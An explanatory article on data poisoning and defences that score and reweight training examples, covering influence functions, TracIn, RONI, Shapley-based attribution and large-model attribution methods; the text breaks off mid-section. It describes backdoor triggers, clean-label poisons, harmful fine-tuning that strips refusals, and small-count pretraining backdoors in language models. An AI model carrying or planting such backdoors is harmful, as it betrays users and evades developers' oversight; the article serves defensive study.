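# Sample-impact scores and importance reweighting against poisoned training data

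## What is poisoned training data, and what does it mean to give an example less weight?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. These are called poisoned examples, and their share of the training set is the poison rate, written ε. Developers who gather text and images from the open web, or who accept data from customers, cannot inspect every item, so poisoned examples can go unnoticed.

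Data poisoning is older than today's language models. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Its list of real cases includes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in under 24 hours in 2016, and senders who aimed millions of emails at Gmail's spam filter to try to retrain it. In January 2026, a campaign named Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed faulty computer code to AI companies' crawlers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, was unsure how many would join in, or whether the companies could just filter out the faulty code.

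In one family of defences, the defender estimates how much each training example affects the model, or how likely the example is to be clean, and then trains with less weight on suspicious examples.

### Training with weights

A model contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. For each training example i, a loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how badly the model does on that example. Training is a search for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all n examples:

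L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(θ)

The search goes in small steps. At each step the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little the other way:

θ ← θ − η · (1/n) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

Here η is the step size. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, not the whole set. Language models are trained the same way. Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a sum of per-example losses. Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the desired answer.

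In the plain average every example counts equally. The weighted version multiplies each loss by a sample weight wᵢ:

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) / Σ wᵢ

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary average again. An example with weight 0.1 influences the parameters a tenth as much as a normal one. An example with weight 0 drops out of both sums, as if the defender had deleted it, so filtering a dataset is a special case of reweighting it.

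The effect is visible in a toy model with a single parameter, which is a guess at the typical value of some quantity. The loss is the squared distance between the guess and each data point, so the guess with the lowest weighted loss is the weighted mean. Nine clean values are all 10, and an attacker has added a tenth value of 110.

| Weight on the poisoned value | Its share of the total weight | Estimated mean |
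|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 15.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 11.1 |
| 0 | 0% | 10 |

With a weight of 1, a single poisoned value among ten doubles the answer to 20. At that guess, the gradients balance. The nine clean values each pull the guess down with a force of 20, or 180 in total, and the poisoned value pulls it up with a force of 180. The poisoned value pulls harder than each clean one because the gradient of a squared loss grows with the distance between the value and the guess. Cutting the poisoned value's weight to 0.1 removes most of the damage, but not all of it.

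The second column generalises. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the expected loss on a poisoned dataset as (1 − ε)L_P + εL_Q, where L_P is the loss on clean data and L_Q the loss on poison. If a defender puts weight w on all the poison and 1 on everything else, the training run behaves as if the poison rate were

ε′ = wε / (1 − ε + wε)

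With ε = 0.1 and w = 0.1, this comes to about 0.011, the 1.1% in the table. The formula assumes that the defender knows which examples are poisoned, and identifying them is the hard part.

### What attackers are after

Some attackers want to make the whole model worse. NIST calls this availability poisoning, while *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls it "indiscriminate". In an early case described in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), poisoned training mail led the spam filter SpamBayes to mark legitimate messages as spam. A developer can usually notice such an attack because the model's ordinary test results fall.

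In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to get one or a few chosen inputs wrong, such as a particular person's pronunciation of a particular digit in a speech recogniser. This kind of poisoning is harder to notice because accuracy on everything else doesn't change.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The trigger might be a small patch in a picture for an image classifier, or a phrase in the prompt for a language model. Goldblum and colleagues classify backdoors separately from other poisoning because they involve both the training data and the input the model receives after training. A backdoored model can pass every normal test as long as the trigger is absent.

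A clean-label poison carries the correct label and looks normal to a human checker. The term describes the poisoned examples, not the attacker's goal, so a clean-label attack can have any of the aims above. The threat is realistic wherever outsiders supply the data but someone else labels it. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file and antivirus tools label it. In image experiments, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) reported success in every trial on a dog-versus-fish task when only the last part of a pretrained network learned from the poisoned data, and in up to 60% of trials when the whole network did. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu and colleagues (2019) reported a success rate above 50% with 1% of the training set poisoned and without access to the victim's network.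 They also point out that the model's overall performance gives no sign of the attack. Poisons that leave accuracy unchanged pass the oldest kind of impact test, which NIST traces to work on spam filters and which excludes an example only if adding it lowers accuracy.

Harmful fine-tuning is a problem specific to language models. AI companies let customers fine-tune a model that has already had safety training, and some of the customers' data may consist of harmful requests with compliant answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, note that the customer need not be malicious. Many never checked their data, and the survey treats this as the more common case. In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction.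 That model is long out of date, but *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) still describes harmful fine-tuning as a significant threat to aligned models.

Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, benign datasets weakened refusals, though to a lesser extent. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that 84 of 138 fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests at a rate at least 10 percentage points higher than before. Nobody had tampered with that data, so it contains no poisoned examples for a defender to find, although particular examples may still do more of the damage than others.

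### How to tell whether a defence works

Two numbers describe the finished model. The attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the share of normal inputs on which it does what it should. A useful defence lowers the attack success rate without lowering clean accuracy much. Either number alone is misleading. For example, a model that had learned nothing would have no backdoor. For harmful fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues use a similar pair of measures, a harmful score for the model's answers and its accuracy on the customer's task. When they mixed more harmful data into the fine-tuning set of a Llama 2 model, the harmful score rose but task accuracy hardly changed.

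Other measures describe how well the defender has found the poison. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 100 poisoned ones, and the defender flags 200 examples, of which 80 are poisoned. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the defender flagged, here 80%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, here 40%. The other 120 flagged examples are clean data that the defender would remove or give less weight.

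Both figures depend on the cutoff the defender chooses, but AUC (the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. When poison is rare, AUC can make a score look much more useful than it is. For example, if a dataset has 10,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones, and 100 odd but clean examples rank above all the poison while the rest rank below it, the AUC is 0.99. Yet a defender who deletes the 100 highest-scoring examples removes no poison.

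### Why not just delete the suspects?

Deleting an example is the right choice when the defender is sure it is poisoned, but usually the defender is not sure. NIST observes that methods for cleaning a dataset work best when the attacker controls a fairly large part of it, and less well against stealthy attacks. It also cites a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data unless the defender makes further assumptions about the attack.

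In the example of the ten values, suppose the defender thinks the 110 is equally likely to be poison or a genuine, unusual reading. The right answer is 10 if it is poison and 20 if it is genuine. Whether the defender deletes the value or keeps it at full weight, the estimate has a 50% chance of being off by 10, so the expected squared error is 50. A weight of about 0.47 gives an estimate of 15, which is off by 5 in either case, so the expected squared error falls to 25.

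Real datasets contain many examples that, like the 110, are unusual but genuine, such as rare dialects, unusual diseases, and odd but correct code. Halder and colleagues analyse this trade-off in a simplified regression model where much of the useful signal sits in rare, extreme examples. Their model caps the influence of extreme values. Lowering the cap reduces the poison's influence but also discards more clean signal, and the best setting depends on the poison rate.

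How much a reduced weight helps also depends on the type of damage. The prospects are good for general loss of quality but look different for backdoors. Halder and colleagues prove that, in the smooth case, the parameters shift in proportion to ε and the extra loss on clean data grows with ε². In the toy example, the squared error of the estimate likewise falls from 100 to about 1.2 as the weight falls from 1 to 0.1. In the language models they trained, general damage followed a less tidy power of the poison rate, with an exponent that changed with model size and training time, but it still shrank as the rate did.

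### A few hundred documents

Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, or roughly 260 billion tokens for the largest. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the data, and repeated each set-up with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

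The backdoor was meant to be harmless, making the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 was enough to mean visibly broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, where the rise exceeded 200 at the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model saw more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not noticeably weaken the attack.

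In a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, the attack's success also tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. When the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger unlocked harmful answers, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

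These numbers pose two problems for a defender. First, high precision is very hard to achieve. A score that wrongly flags 1% of clean text would flag 2.6 billion clean tokens in the largest run, which has only 420,000 poisoned ones. Second, for recall, the number of poisoned documents missed matters, not the percentage caught. If an attacker plants 500 and the defender finds half, 250 remain at full weight.

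A weight of 0.1 might not have neutralized the 250 poisoned documents, even though simple arithmetic makes them equivalent to 25, well below the 100 that failed. An attacker could plant ten times as many, and the arithmetic may be wrong. Souly and colleagues noticed that models needed more poisoned examples when these were concentrated in the same batches, and they suspect that the attack's success depends on the number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. A document with a small weight still contributes to a step, though more weakly. The experiments did not vary the weights, so they cannot show whether reducing them would have stopped the attack, but they are a good reason not to treat a small weight as zero.

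The result has limits. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the team did not check whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Later findings on model size are mixed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues found that attack success grew with model size and that a weak effect remained at 2,500 documents, and they concluded that filters would need "near-perfect recall". In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the poison shifted a model's preferences between named entities. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15% of the effect after instruction tuning, compared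 with about 40% at 65 million.

### Scoring and weighting

A defender who reweights data scores each example, then converts the scores into the weights wᵢ in the training loss. The score may be an impact score, such as an influence function, which uses gradients and curvature to estimate how a slight change in the example's weight would affect the model. It may instead estimate how likely the example is to be clean. The defender can convert scores to weights with a cut-off that deletes the worst-scoring examples, a smooth curve, or an importance weight, which is the ratio of an example's probability under clean data to its probability under the data actually collected. Some methods learn the weights during training and so combine the two steps.

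Scoring and reweighting can each fail separately. In the ten-value example, a defender who correctly identifies the 110 but only halves its weight still gets an average of 15.3. A defender who trusts a bad score and deletes a clean 10 instead of the 110 gets 21.1, which is worse than doing nothing. Precision, recall and AUC measure only the scoring, while the attack success rate after retraining measures the combined effect of the scores and the weights.

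## How is the effect of a single training example measured?

The direct way to measure an example's effect is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model once with the example and once without it, then comparing the results. Most other impact scores estimate the same difference, or a related quantity, without the second training run. Every comparison needs a query, which is the test example or examples on which the defender measures the loss.

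In the toy model of nine clean 10s and one poisoned 110, the loss of a guess θ on a value x is (θ − x)²/2. The factor of 1/2 doesn't change the best guess, and it makes the gradient θ − x. If the query is a clean 10, training on all ten values gives a guess of 20 and a query loss of 50. Training without the poisoned value gives a guess of 10 and lowers the loss to 0. Leaving out one of the clean values instead gives a guess of 21.1 and raises the loss to 61.7.

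Leave-one-out retraining takes n + 1 training runs for n examples, and neural networks need more. Two runs on identical data produce slightly different models because the starting weights and the order of the data are random, and this difference can be much larger than the effect of one example. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured true leave-one-out effects for a small language model on a task with only 1,024 training examples. It removed just 50 of them, one at a time, and repeated each removal with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,500 training runs.

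### Reject On Negative Impact

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, turned the with-and-without comparison into a defence for SpamBayes. In what they call a dictionary attack, the poisoned spam contains huge numbers of ordinary words, which the filter then counts as signs of spam. Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each email before the filter learns from it:

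1. Draw 20 emails from the pool as a small training set and 50 as a validation set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails, and another on the 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many more of the 50 validation emails the second filter gets wrong.
4. Do this for five random draws, take the average, and reject the candidate if it does significant damage.

In a preliminary test, RONI rejected every dictionary-attack email and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Training on an attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while training on an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4, so a single cut-off separated the two groups.

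The procedure takes up to ten training runs per candidate, or up to 100,000 for an inbox of 10,000 emails. This is practical for SpamBayes because its training consists mostly of counting words. The tiny training sets also make the candidate's effect visible, since it is one email in 21. The same message would have almost no effect among 10,000 emails. The method does not carry over to neural networks, because a network trained from scratch on 20 examples learns almost nothing.

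RONI failed against what Nelson and colleagues call focused attacks, in which the attacker wants the filter to block one specific future email, such as a competitor's bid. The validation emails may not resemble that email, so the attack can leave their classification unchanged. Any score that uses a query has this weakness, because a targeted poison or a backdoor may not worsen the model's predictions on the query.

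### Changing a weight slightly

An influence function estimates how removing a training example would change a model, without training the model a second time. It uses derivatives to calculate how the trained model would shift if the example's weight in the training loss changed by a tiny amount, then extrapolates to full removal. The idea comes from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to modern machine learning.

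Write R(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(θ) for the average training loss and θ̂ for the parameters that minimise it. Now add a small extra weight δ to the loss of one example z:

θ̂(δ) = the θ that minimises R(θ) + δ ℓ_z(θ)

Setting δ = 0 gives the ordinary model. Setting δ = −1/n cancels the example's share of the average, which is equivalent to deleting the example. Lowering its sample weight from 1 to w corresponds to δ = (w − 1)/n, so the same calculation covers both deletion and reweighting.

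At a minimum the gradient is zero:

∇R(θ̂(δ)) + δ ∇ℓ_z(θ̂(δ)) = 0

Differentiate this equation with respect to δ and then set δ to 0. By the chain rule, the first term becomes H · dθ̂/dδ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The second term gives ∇ℓ_z(θ̂), plus a part that still carries the factor δ and so vanishes. What remains is

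H · dθ̂/dδ + ∇ℓ_z(θ̂) = 0

and therefore

dθ̂/dδ = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z(θ̂)

Giving an example extra weight moves the parameters against that example's gradient, as a training step would, but the inverse Hessian rescales the move. Koh and Liang interpret the Hessian as a measure of the other training examples' resistance to the change. The parameters move far in directions where the training loss is nearly flat and only a little where it rises steeply.

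The last step is to find the effect on the query q. The chain rule multiplies the parameter change by the query's gradient:

I(z, q) = −∇ℓ_q(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z(θ̂)

Deleting the example changes the query loss by about −I(z, q)/n.

### Signs

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) includes the minus sign, so a positive score means that extra weight on the example raises the query loss. Positive scores therefore mark examples that are harmful to the query, and negative scores mark helpful ones. Many papers drop the minus sign and score the effect of removing the example, or the benefit of training on it, so that a positive score means the example is helpful. A defender who confuses the two conventions will delete the most helpful examples instead of the most harmful.

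The sign also depends on the query's label. Suppose a poisoned model calls a certain dog a fish. The poisons are harmful to a query that pairs the picture with the label "dog", but they are among the most helpful examples for a query that pairs it with "fish", the model's answer. Either query can expose the poisons, but they appear at opposite ends of the two rankings.

### The ten values again

In the toy model, each loss has a second derivative of 1, so the Hessian, their average, is also 1. The trained guess is 20, and the gradient of the poisoned value's loss there is 20 − 110 = −90. The formula therefore gives dθ̂/dδ = 90. Deleting that value corresponds to δ = −1/10, so the predicted shift is −9 and the predicted guess is 11, compared with the exact answer of 10.

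The gap arises because the formula keeps the curvature fixed. Deleting the poisoned value also removes its tenth of the Hessian, leaving 0.9 from the nine clean values. Dividing the predicted −9 by 0.9 gives the correct −10. Smaller changes in weight produce smaller errors. For a sample weight of 0.5, the formula predicts a guess of 15.5, and the exact answer is 15.3. In a dataset of 10,000 values, the error from deleting one would be 0.01% of the shift.

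The error is larger for the query loss. The query's gradient is 10, so the poisoned value's influence score is −10 × (−90) = 900, and the formula predicts that deleting the value will lower the loss by 90. But the loss is only 50 and cannot fall below 0. The formula overshoots because it extends a straight line from a curve that flattens out. A clean value scores −100, so deleting it should raise the loss by 10, and the true rise is 11.7. The scores rank the values correctly, even though the estimate for the poisoned value is badly off. They are therefore good enough for choosing which examples to inspect, but not for measuring how much damage each one does.

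### The cost of the Hessian

A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. For a million parameters that is a trillion numbers, or 4 terabytes at four bytes each, and inverting the matrix takes on the order of p³ operations. Koh and Liang avoid writing out the Hessian by repeatedly multiplying it by vectors, which converges on s = H⁻¹∇ℓ_q. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. The defender computes s once per query, then computes one gradient per training example and takes its product with s.

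An algorithm called LiSSA does the repeated multiplications on random samples of the training data. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits trained on 55,000 images, Koh and Liang ran 5,000 of these steps ten times, using one image per step. The resulting scores closely predicted the results of actual retraining. The match is much less reliable in deep networks. Zhu and Cangelosi also note that LiSSA often needs thousands of steps.

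One reason for the trouble is that the derivation assumes a model at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. A neural network's loss is not bowl-shaped, and developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum. The Hessian may then have directions in which the loss curves downwards, and inverting it can make a helpful example appear harmful. The usual fix combines the Gauss-Newton approximation with damping. The Gauss-Newton approximation treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their current values, which rules out downward curvature. Damping adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, so that no direction is perfectly flat. If λ is tiny, nearly flat directions dominate the scores. If it is very large, the inverse is almost the same in all directions, and the scores lose most of the curvature information.

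### Following the training run

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which measures an example's effect during the actual training run rather than what would have happened without it. In its ideal form, the score adds up the fall in the query loss at every step that used the example. If each step uses a single example, the scores of all examples sum to the total fall in the query loss over training.

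In practice nobody knows the query in advance, so the method works from gradients. A training step on example z moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ_z. To a first approximation, the query loss falls by the step size times the product of the two gradients:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ_q(θₜ) · ∇ℓ_z(θₜ)

The sum runs over the steps t that used z. A positive score means that the example reduced the query loss, which is the reverse of the sign convention for influence functions above. Pruthi and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. On a small digit classifier, the predicted and actual changes in loss per step had a correlation of 0.978.

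When training uses batches, the gradient form can also give each example its own share of the loss change, because the batch gradient is an average of the individual gradients. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that equal shares would hide the difference between the examples that helped and those that hurt.

Replaying every step still takes too much compute, so the practical version uses saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. It computes the gradient product at each checkpoint and sums the results, weighted by step size. With k checkpoints, this takes k gradients per training example and no Hessian. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that accuracy may suffer because the selected checkpoints stand in for the whole run.

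Researchers disagree about which checkpoints to use, because the same example can look helpful at one and harmful at another. In the toy model, when the guess has climbed to 5 early in training, the poisoned value has a gradient of −105 and the query has one of −5. Their product is +525, so the poison looks very helpful, and at that point it is, because it pulls the guess up towards 10 as the other values do. At the final guess of 20, the product is −900, so the poison looks harmful.

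Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, conclude from this kind of drift that scores should use only the final model. Pruthi and colleagues instead recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. By the end of training a network fits most of its data, so the gradients are tiny and scores from the last checkpoint alone can be noisy. In their image experiments, different checkpoints also exposed different errors. An early one ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, and a later one ranked more mislabelled trucks there. The toy model cannot show which advice is better, because its one parameter can never fit both the clean values and the poison, whereas a large network can.

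### Leaving out the curvature

Yang and colleagues recommend replacing the inverse Hessian in the influence function with the identity matrix, which reduces the score to a product of gradients at the final model. Computing it requires one gradient per training example and one for the query set. A refinement averages the scores over several variants of the model. It needs no further training because the variants are made by randomly switching off parts of the network (dropout).

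Koh and Liang tested the effect of leaving out the Hessian on a classifier trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image with the same label as the query was scored as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful. In fact, many harmful images had the same label as the query. Such a score is of little use against clean-label poison, because its sign only shows whether a training image has the same label as the query.

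Yang and colleagues argue that using a badly estimated Hessian is worse than using none. In a small artificial task with a neural network, the plain gradient product separated mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones, but ordinary influence scores did not. They then removed the 5% of examples with the worst scores from five image datasets with noisy labels. Average accuracy was 80.9% without any removal, 82.1% with LiSSA, 82.3% with the gradient product and 82.9% with the dropout version. TracIn with several checkpoints lowered it to 80.1%. These differences are small, and accidental labelling errors are easier to find than poison designed to look normal. Still, the results suggest that a crude score can be enough when the defender only needs to know which examples do harm, not how much.

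### Self-influence

All of these scores require a query, and a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants may have no good one. Self-influence uses each training example as its own query. In the TracIn version, the gradient product becomes the squared length of the example's own gradient:

Self-influence(z) = Σ ηₜ ‖∇ℓ_z(θₜ)‖²

A high score means that training on the example greatly reduced the loss on it. Outliers typically score high because training on the other examples does not help the model fit them. At the final guess in the toy model, the poisoned value scores 90² = 8,100 and each clean value scores 10² = 100.

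Pruthi and colleagues tested self-influence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They mislabelled 10% of the images, giving each one the incorrect class that a trained model scored highest. More than 80% of the mislabelled images ranked in the top fifth by self-influence, but more than half of the images in that fifth were correctly labelled.

Self-influence measures how unusual an example is, not whether it is harmful. The score is a squared length, which is never negative, so it cannot be used to distinguish a rare but useful example from a poisoned one. In the toy model, the 110 would have the same score if it were a genuine reading.

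### Averages over random subsets

In most large datasets, removing one example has almost no effect, which limits leave-one-out even when the effect is calculated exactly. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a backdoor planted in CIFAR-10 by 50 poisoned images. The researchers trained many models on random subsets of the data and measured how strongly each one predicted the attacker's label on a triggered image. Removing up to half of the data at random made no difference. The backdoor faded only in smaller subsets, somewhere between 50% and 10% of the original size.

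Their remedy is to measure an example's effect where it has one. The average marginal effect (AME) is the expected change in the model's behaviour when example z joins a random subset S of the other examples:

AME(z) = E[ U(S with z) − U(S) ]

U(S) is the behaviour of interest in a model trained on S, such as the probability of a certain answer. Lin and colleagues draw an inclusion probability at random and then include each example with that probability, so that they cover both small and large subsets. If they draw the probability uniformly between 0 and 1, every subset size is equally likely, and the AME equals the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

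An exact Shapley value requires training a model on every subset of the n training examples, or 2ⁿ models. The best earlier approximation needed a number of models that grows slightly faster than n. Lin and colleagues need a number proportional to k log n, where k is the number of examples that matter. They train models on random subsets, then fit a LASSO regression to predict each model's behaviour from the examples it was trained on. LASSO favours solutions in which most coefficients are exactly zero. After a known rescaling, each coefficient estimates one example's average marginal effect (AME). The same models can be reused for any number of queries.

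The method still takes a lot of compute. For the backdoor with 50 poisoned images, the reported settings work out to about 12,500 training runs, although each run takes less compute because it fine-tunes the existing model on a subset instead of training from scratch. The reduction in the number of runs depends on the assumption that few examples matter, which is reasonable for a rare poison but not for a model whose behaviour draws on its whole training set.

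Datamodels come from the same kind of experiment. They are functions that use the list of examples a model was trained on to predict its output on a query, and researchers fit them to the results of many training runs. TRAK is designed to make similar predictions with far fewer models. It treats a trained network as approximately linear in its parameters, takes the gradients from a small number of trained models, and shrinks them by random projection, which replaces a very long list of numbers with a much shorter list of random combinations. Its predictions therefore rely on the linear approximation rather than on direct evidence from retraining.

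### Scores for large models

In a language model with billions of parameters, a single gradient is as large as the model, so a defender must either recompute the gradient of every training example for each new batch of queries or compute them all once and store them in compressed form.

EK-FAC takes the first route and simplifies the curvature. It treats each layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers, and assumes that a layer's inputs vary independently of the gradients at its output. The layer's curvature matrix then splits into two much smaller ones. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full matrix would have about 5.6 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have about 10 million together. EK-FAC then corrects the approximation by measuring how much the gradients actually vary along the directions defined by the smaller matrices.

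LoGRA stores compressed gradients. A layer's gradient is a table with one row per output and one column per input, and LoGRA shrinks both dimensions by random projection. If each is reduced eightfold, the layer described above keeps 96 × 384 = 36,864 numbers per training example. Over hundreds of thousands of examples and dozens of layers, these numbers fill a large disk. In Li and colleagues' tests, reading them back took 96% of the time needed to answer a query.

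LoRIF, their own method, approximates each layer's gradient table as the product of one column and one row. For a single token, this is exact. The gradient for a whole text is the sum of many such tables, but one column and one row still capture a useful part of it. LoRIF can therefore shrink each side of the table only fourfold, to 192 × 768, and still store 192 + 768 = 960 numbers instead of 147,456. It also compresses the curvature by keeping only the strongest directions of variation across the training gradients and treating all others alike.

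Li and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters, using about 233,000 training examples and 487 queries. They retrained the model on random subsets of the examples and measured how well the scores predicted the order of the results, where a value of 1 would be a perfect prediction.

| Method | Agreement with retraining | Storage | Time for all queries |
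|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, best quality | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, compact | 0.21 | 16.6 GiB | 25.5 seconds |
| Gradient product, no curvature | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |

Dropping the curvature ruins the prediction here. The apparent contradiction with Yang and colleagues comes from a difference between the two tests. Predicting the results of retraining requires the relative size of every example's effect, but a rough sign is enough to sort bad labels from good ones. Even the best figure in the table leaves most of the variation unexplained.

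On Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, LoRIF scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples against 1,000 queries in 844 seconds, using 1.3 TiB of storage. That excludes the preparation, which requires a gradient for every training example. Retraining a model this large to check the scores was infeasible, so Li and colleagues took one extra training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the query's probability rose. By this measure, LoRIF did about twice as well as LoGRA. They have not applied LoRIF to a full pretraining corpus.

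Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train briefly on the query instead of computing a gradient for each training example. They can do this because the influence formula gives the same number when the training example and the query are swapped. They train one copy of the model for ten steps to make the query more likely, and another for ten steps to make it less likely. A training example's score is the difference between its losses under the two copies.

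As a check, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages from a small literary corpus and retrained a GPT-2-style model from scratch. This raised the loss on the query text more than removing passages picked using three other methods, though they tried only four texts. Each query requires two passes over the whole training set. The score also discards the sign, so it identifies examples connected with the query but doesn't show whether they push the model towards or away from it.

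### Poisons act together

An attacker rarely relies on one example, and the effect of a group is generally not the sum of its members' effects. Suppose an attacker plants 50 poisoned examples, and the backdoor works perfectly if the training set contains enough of them and not at all otherwise. The examples' scores then depend on how many the backdoor needs to work.

| Poisons needed | Effect of removing one | Sum of the 50 single effects | Effect of removing all 50 | Shapley value of each |
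|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 0.02 |

In the first row, any 40 of the poisons could be removed without consequence, so leave-one-out gives each poison a score of zero, the same as an irrelevant clean example. In the second row, every poison is necessary, and the leave-one-out scores add up to fifty times the real total effect. Real backdoors are less abrupt, but the CIFAR-10 experiment of Lin and colleagues looks much more like the first row, as would a set of 500 poisoned documents where 250 are enough. The Shapley value is the same in both rows because it also counts the smaller subsets in which adding one more poison activates the backdoor. However, it is small and shrinks as the attacker adds more poison. With 500 examples it would be 0.002 each, which a defender would struggle to distinguish from training noise.

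Influence functions have a milder form of the same problem. They are linear in the weights, so the score of a group is always the sum of the individual scores. Suppose the toy dataset contains nine clean 10s and nine poisoned 110s, so that the trained guess is 60. Influence functions predict that deleting one poisoned value will lower the guess by 50/18, or about 2.8, and that deleting all nine will lower it by 25, to 35. Deleting all nine actually lowers it to 10. The prediction covers only half of the shift because the nine poisoned values also supplied half of the curvature. Self-influence can't distinguish poisoned from clean values in this dataset, because every value lies 50 away from the guess and therefore scores 2,500.

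Pruthi and colleagues cite near-identical examples as a case in favour of TracIn. Deleting one of several copies changes nothing, although the copies together may matter a great deal. TracIn scores each copy on the training steps that used it, so redundancy does not automatically reduce the score to zero. But TracIn describes the actual training run and does not predict what the model would have learned without any of the copies, since it might have learned the same thing from other examples.

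A defender can also score groups directly when the data has natural groups. Lin and colleagues score all the data from one user or web address together, which leaves fewer things to score and keeps poisons from the same source together. In a set of product reviews from 300,000 users, they first looked for suspicious blocks of 1,000 users and then for individual users within those blocks. With 1,500 models trained on random subsets, this found about 60% of the poisoned users with almost no false alarms, while scoring users one by one with that many models had not yet found any. An attacker can remove this advantage by spreading the poisons over many unrelated accounts.

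## Do impact scores find the poisoned examples in image classifiers?

Impact scores can find much of the poison in an image classifier's training data if the defender measures influence on an input that the attack has changed. Measuring influence on ordinary test images is much less reliable, because a well-made backdoor hardly affects them.

### The choice of query

A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows the problem. Its output is a times the ordinary content of an image plus b times the trigger, which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Every clean image has content 1, no trigger and a correct output of 1. The attacker adds images with the same content plus the trigger, and labels them −1.

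Training fits both groups exactly with a = 1 and b = −2. Without the poison, a would still end at 1 but b would stay at its starting value of 0.

| Query | Output with the poison | Output without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 1 | 1 |
| Image with the trigger | −1 | 1 |

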